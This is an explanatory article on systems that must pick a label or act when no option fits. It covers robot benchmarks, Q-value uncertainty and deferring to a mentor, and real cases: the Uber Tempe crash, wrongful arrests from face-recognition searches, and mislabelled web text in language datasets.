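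A robot that fails an impossible task may still have tried to do it. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) altered ordinary instructions so that they contradicted themselves or the scene, then checked whether eight models still completed the original task. The models did so in 22.5% to 77.2% of trials, and in 64.3% on average when the new instruction named something that wasn't there. In many of the other trials, the robot still attempted the original task. On tasks that a model could do under the normal instruction, the arm covered an average of 59% to 74% of its usual approach to the original object before failing.

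Telling the models to check the request first gave mixed results. One model completed 20.8 percentage points fewer of the altered tasks, but also 38.8 points fewer of the ordinary ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* that a robot that abandons a task partway may drop what it is holding, so it also needs to learn how to stop.

### Estimated action values

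Controllers trained by reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, often choose the action with the highest value. The value *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting well afterwards.

Unlike softmax probabilities, these values have an absolute scale, so a low best value can signal that every action is poor. Suppose a robot estimates the values of its three actions at 8, 3 and 1 in one state and at 1, −4 and −6 in another. A softmax would give the same probabilities in both states, but if calling a person has a value of 2, the robot should act in the first state and call in the second.

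A robot's best available action can have a low value even when its list of actions is complete. A robot that has just dropped a glass, for example, may have no good action left. Values also fall towards the end of a task, when little reward is left to earn. Comparing the best value with that of a fallback, such as calling a person, is therefore more informative than comparing it with a fixed threshold.

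The larger problem is that the estimates are unreliable in unfamiliar states. A common training rule moves each estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state and γ is a discount on later rewards. As *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) points out, a controller that learns from a fixed dataset never updates its values for states or actions missing from the data. Suppose three actions are each truly worth 0 in an unfamiliar state, but the estimates are 4, −3 and −1. The best value appears to be 4, so the robot acts when it should call a person. Taking the maximum favours whichever action the controller overestimates most, and the training rule passes the error back to earlier states. *Q-Distribution guided Q-learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2024) calls correcting this overestimation crucial.

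The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes one remedy that estimates how uncertain each value is and subtracts a multiple of that uncertainty. If three networks estimate an action's value at 9, 4 and −1, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 5. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean gives −1, and the robot calls a person.

The uncertainty alone can also serve as a warning. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses it to flag unfamiliar situations, and an earlier version of that work (2019) suggests handing control to a human supervisor in those situations. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares three signals for switching to a safer controller: unfamiliar states, uncertainty about the best action and uncertainty about its value. The last two can also reveal poor training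 in familiar states. But networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer. *Dealing with the Unknown* also notes that most corrections target unseen actions and don't explicitly handle unseen states.

### Asking a mentor to avoid catastrophe

Trial and error can correct bad estimates, but not if the first error is irreparable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces a series of situations and in each can either act or ask a mentor what to do. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

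The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, m_t) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Here *x*ₜ is the situation, *m*ₜ is the mentor's action, *y*ₜ is the agent's action, and μₜ is the chance that an action avoids catastrophe at that step. The goal is for both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as *T* grows.

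The agent never observes these chances, so it needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation, instead of asking again, lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations. If *L* is 0.05 and the distance is 0.2, the chance falls by at most 0.01. Metal and plastic bowls can look alike, so the assumption requires a description of the situation that distinguishes them, but the agent doesn't need to know which description that is.

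Even with this assumption, they prove that no method works in general. In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. The goal is achievable if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known family of rules that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. One version of this condition requires the family to have a finite VC dimension and the situations not to be too concentrated in any small region. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions permanently change what they face later. Regret and the number of questions then both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

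These theorems compare the agent with a mentor who chooses from the same list of actions. If every action on the list leads to catastrophe, the mentor fails too, and an agent that copies the mentor has no regret.

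## Records of deployed systems that had to pick a label

Systems that have to choose a label are already used on public roads, in police departments and to collect text from the web. Their mistakes have consequences that a benchmark can't reproduce, but the causes are often harder to establish. The most complete record is of a fatal crash involving a self-driving test car.

### The crash in Tempe

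On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car's logs recorded how the software labelled her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, sets out the sequence of labels in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

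The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It predicted the object's path from its previous positions and from a typical goal for its label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, that goal was normally to continue along the lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the previous positions. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as standing still and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

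| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
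| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

She was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never predicted that she would cross it. At 1.5 seconds, it treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer to the right of her. She was walking in that direction, and 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room to pass.

By then the software could not stop the car within its own limits. Uber had capped braking at 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. When a situation required braking beyond these limits, the software held off braking for one second to rule out a false alarm and give the human operator time to take over. If a crash was still unavoidable within the limits, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to soften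 the impact. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

The software first applied the label "other", its version of "none of the above", 5.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 100 metres away and travelling at almost 45 mph. A catch-all label like this helps only if a safe action goes with it. Braking at 2.5 m/s², a little over a third of the software's limit, would have stopped the car in roughly 80 metres. But a car that braked for every unknown object would also stop for many harmless ones, and Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. Assuming that an unknown object keeps moving as before would have been less disruptive, but that requires the object's previous positions, which the software threw away.

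The logs record the labels and the predicted paths, but not why the labels kept changing. A plausible explanation is that a person pushing a bicycle looks like neither a typical pedestrian nor a typical cyclist. The correct label, "pedestrian", was available, so the crash isn't a pure case of a list with no correct label. But the software had no suitable goal to assign to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to watch for people crossing this way. Even without such a goal, the software might have predicted her path from her speed if it had labelled her a pedestrian for long enough.

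Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changed, to account for people crossing away from crosswalks, and to brake without the one-second delay. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time to avoid her. But because the new version labelled her correctly, the simulation doesn't show how well it would have performed with a wrong or changing label.

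According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a video on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The board also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a failure to counter the inattention that automation encourages. In late 2017, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving tests, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

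### Face searches that always return somebody

Police use face recognition to try to identify an unknown person in a photograph. The software compares the photograph with every face in a database, gives each comparison a similarity score and returns a ranked list of candidates. According to an October 2025 test report by Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a search generally has one setting for how many of the top matches to return and another for how similar a face must be to appear on the list.

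Some face in the database will always be the most similar, even if the person being searched for isn't there. But unlike a softmax probability, a similarity score can be low for every candidate. If the three best candidates score 0.41, 0.38 and 0.22, a search with a threshold of 0.6 returns nobody. Without a threshold, it returns all three, with an innocent person at the top.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) calls a search with a threshold of zero "investigation" and one with a higher threshold "identification". An investigation returns a full list of candidates for a person to check, whereas an identification can return an empty list.

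The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the database that still return somebody. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, NIST sets a threshold that limits this rate to 0.003 and compares how often algorithms miss people who are in the database. At that threshold, about three in 1,000 searches for people outside the database would return a false candidate. With no threshold and 20 candidates per search, the same 1,000 searches would return 20,000 false candidates. A good result in the thresholded test is therefore weak evidence of how trustworthy an algorithm's top candidate is when police search without a threshold.

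A larger database makes a false match more likely, just as adding options does when each gets a separate yes/no question, so a threshold that works for one database may be too low for a larger one. The trade publication ID Tech reports that NIST also measures how error rates change with database size. NIST's reports on individual algorithms now show how even a low threshold can shorten the list a person has to check.

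The quality of the photographs matters too. NIST (2021) reports that every algorithm had a lower miss rate when unsuitable test images were left out. The unsuitable images included profile views, tattoos of faces and faces printed on T-shirts. Police can't always choose a better image.

Face searches have contributed to several wrongful arrests in the United States. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches. A face search on a still from a shop's security video had returned his driving-licence photograph, and a security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him from a set of photographs. He was not the thief, and prosecutors dropped the case. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. A face search had returned her photograph, and the victim had picked it from a line-up. Prosecutors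 also dropped that case.

It's impossible to tell from a wrongful arrest alone what went wrong in the search. If the offender's photograph was missing from the database, every candidate was wrong and a threshold might have helped. If it was there but ranked below an innocent person's, the police needed a better algorithm or a clearer image.

The line-ups were weak confirmation in either case. A face search selects people who resemble the offender, so a witness may pick the same person because of that resemblance. This is more likely because eyewitnesses tend to pick somebody from any line-up.

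Detroit agreed to new rules when it settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. A face search can still return the wrong people, but police there may no longer arrest somebody solely because of a search, or because of a line-up that follows from one without independent evidence linking the person to the crime. The city also agreed to review cases since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

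### Web text assigned to the wrong language

Developers use language identifiers to sort web pages before training translation systems and language models on them. An identifier has a fixed list of languages, and the web contains a lot of text that belongs to none of them. *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) describes running an identifier for 224 languages on about 100 billion web documents. Its median F1 score on clean test text was 0.968. But when people checked samples of what it had collected for a selection of mostly rare languages, the median share of sentences in the right language was 5.5%.

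Much of the rest was not ordinary text in any language. The table shows some of the commonest problems.

| Language label | What much of the text contained | Share of collected text |
|---|---|---|
| Dimli | Web-page code | 93.1% |
| Varhadi | Garbled text from PDF files | 90.8% |
| Lambadi | Words with a space between every letter | 72.1% |
| Oromo | The English word "essay" | 64.4% |
| Fula | Web addresses | 44.5% |

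The identifier relied on short sequences of letters. "Essa" is one of the most common four-letter sequences in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, so the identifier labeled English sentences that repeated the word "essay" as Oromo. The Oromo collection had too little real Oromo text to outweigh these sentences, though the same number of misplaced sentences would hardly have affected the English collection.

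A base-rate calculation shows how a very accurate identifier can produce such a bad collection. If a language makes up a share *x* of the web, and the identifier finds a share *r* of its pages but wrongly accepts a share *f* of all others, the share of collected pages that are in the right language is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{xr}{xr+(1-x)f}$$

Caswell and colleagues give the example of a language with 10,000 pages on a web of 100 billion. An identifier that finds 99% of them collects 9,900 pages. If it also accepts 0.01% of other pages, it adds about 10 million wrong ones, so only 0.1% of the collection is in the right language. For even half of the collection to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10 million.

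An ordinary test would not reveal the problem. If the test had 10,000 pages in each of 201 languages, the same identifier would collect 9,900 correct pages for the rare language and about 200 wrong ones, a precision of 98%. The identifier's error rates are the same in both cases, but the rare language makes up a far larger share of the test than of the web.

Discarding sentences with too few known words raised the median share of text in the right language to 52.5%, and a stronger identifier raised it to 71.2%. For Guinea-Bissau Creole, none of the sampled sentences were correct before or after filtering. The language resembles both Portuguese, which is much more common online, and Papiamentu, which the identifier didn't cover.

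Training an identifier on the true proportions of languages can cause the opposite error. In *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026), Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues compare English, which makes up 40% of texts, with a rare language that makes up one in a million. Even if a text's features are 100 times as likely in the rare language, English comes out 4,000 times as probable. In an online group that used both languages equally, the rare language would be 100 times as probable. They therefore recommend using context, such as where a message was posted, to estimate which languages are likely.

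Context can't help identify a language that isn't on the list, because its probability is zero. Dent and colleagues entered a sentence in Louisiana Creole into Google Translate, which labelled it Bambara, a West African language, and produced nonsense. Users could change the label to Haitian Creole or French, but not to Louisiana Creole.

Similar errors have reached widely used training data. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to check samples from 205 collections of text, each for a particular language or language pair. Fifteen samples contained no correct sentences, and fewer than half of the sentences were usable in 87 samples. Language identification didn't cause all of these errors, since most of the 87 came from collections of translated sentences, where a bad translation also counted as an error. Only 20 of the 87 were among the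 99 samples of single-language text.

In the single-language collections of mC4, a dataset built to train a multilingual language model, an average of 16% of sentences were in the wrong language and 11% weren't language at all. Much of the text labeled Shona was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. Kreutzer and colleagues attribute many such mix-ups to languages missing from the language identifier's list.

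These problems are easy to overlook because large languages dominate the totals. In the mC4 audit, 72% of sentences were correct when every language counted equally, compared with 93% when languages counted in proportion to their size.

### A label for text that isn't language

Recent language identifiers have tried to reject unsuitable text more directly. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the previous version of the identifier gave one of its existing labels to computer code, broken text and unlisted languages. The developers of a large web dataset had used that version with a softmax threshold of 0.5 and separate rules for removing text that wasn't language. It still labelled so much stray text as Ligurian, a language of north-west Italy, that they called Ligurian a "trash bin".

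In one test, the identifier classified 31% of the texts labelled Occitan as Ligurian. Four of the seven translations that made up those texts turned out to be mislabelled and were actually in Francoprovençal, which wasn't on the identifier's list.

The new version has 194 languages and a "not a language" label, trained on examples of noise. The label doesn't cover real languages missing from the list, for which the developers still rely on the 0.5 threshold. In a test on parliamentary speeches, the new version also often gave the label to real Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian when the text was colloquial, with run-on sentences and little punctuation. Dataset developers who discard everything with this label will lose some of the informal writing that is already scarce for small languages.

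Another safeguard is to keep a text only if two identifiers agree on its language. Fedorova and colleagues found that this gave the fewest false positives on three general tests. But on Twitter posts by Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian users, the two identifiers never agreed, so the rule would have rejected every user's posts.

Good results on clean text are still a poor guide to performance on the web. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested eight language identifiers on several collections, including a new set of speaker-labelled web text in 109 languages and varieties. They found that existing tests overestimated accuracy on web text for many languages, and that no identifier did well on every kind of text.

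### Cases missing from the records

Investigators study fatal crashes in detail but rarely examine trips in which a car mislabels a pedestrian and passes safely. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* counts 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in self-driving mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. The test car hit something in two, and in one of those it struck a bent post that was partly in its lane. These figures don't show how often labels changed on uneventful trips. If labels changed just as often for pedestrians whom the cars avoided, unstable labels would be a poor predictor of crashes.

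The known wrongful arrests don't provide an error rate either. A case usually becomes public only if the person arrested can prove their innocence and get the attention of a lawyer or journalist. Searches in which an officer correctly rejected every candidate are even less likely to be reported. Without a count of all searches, nobody can calculate how often they lead to a wrongful arrest, or compare that rate with the rate for arrests based on eyewitnesses alone.

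The audits of web text come closer to measuring a rate because people checked samples whether or not anybody had complained, but the samples were still selective. Kreutzer and colleagues concentrated on the smallest collections and on languages for which they could find speakers, so their averages don't describe the datasets as a whole. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing identifiers to find text for their annotators, so they could miss text that those identifiers failed to recognise. Checking a random sample of the web would avoid this, but annotators might have to read an enormous number of pages to find one in a rare language.
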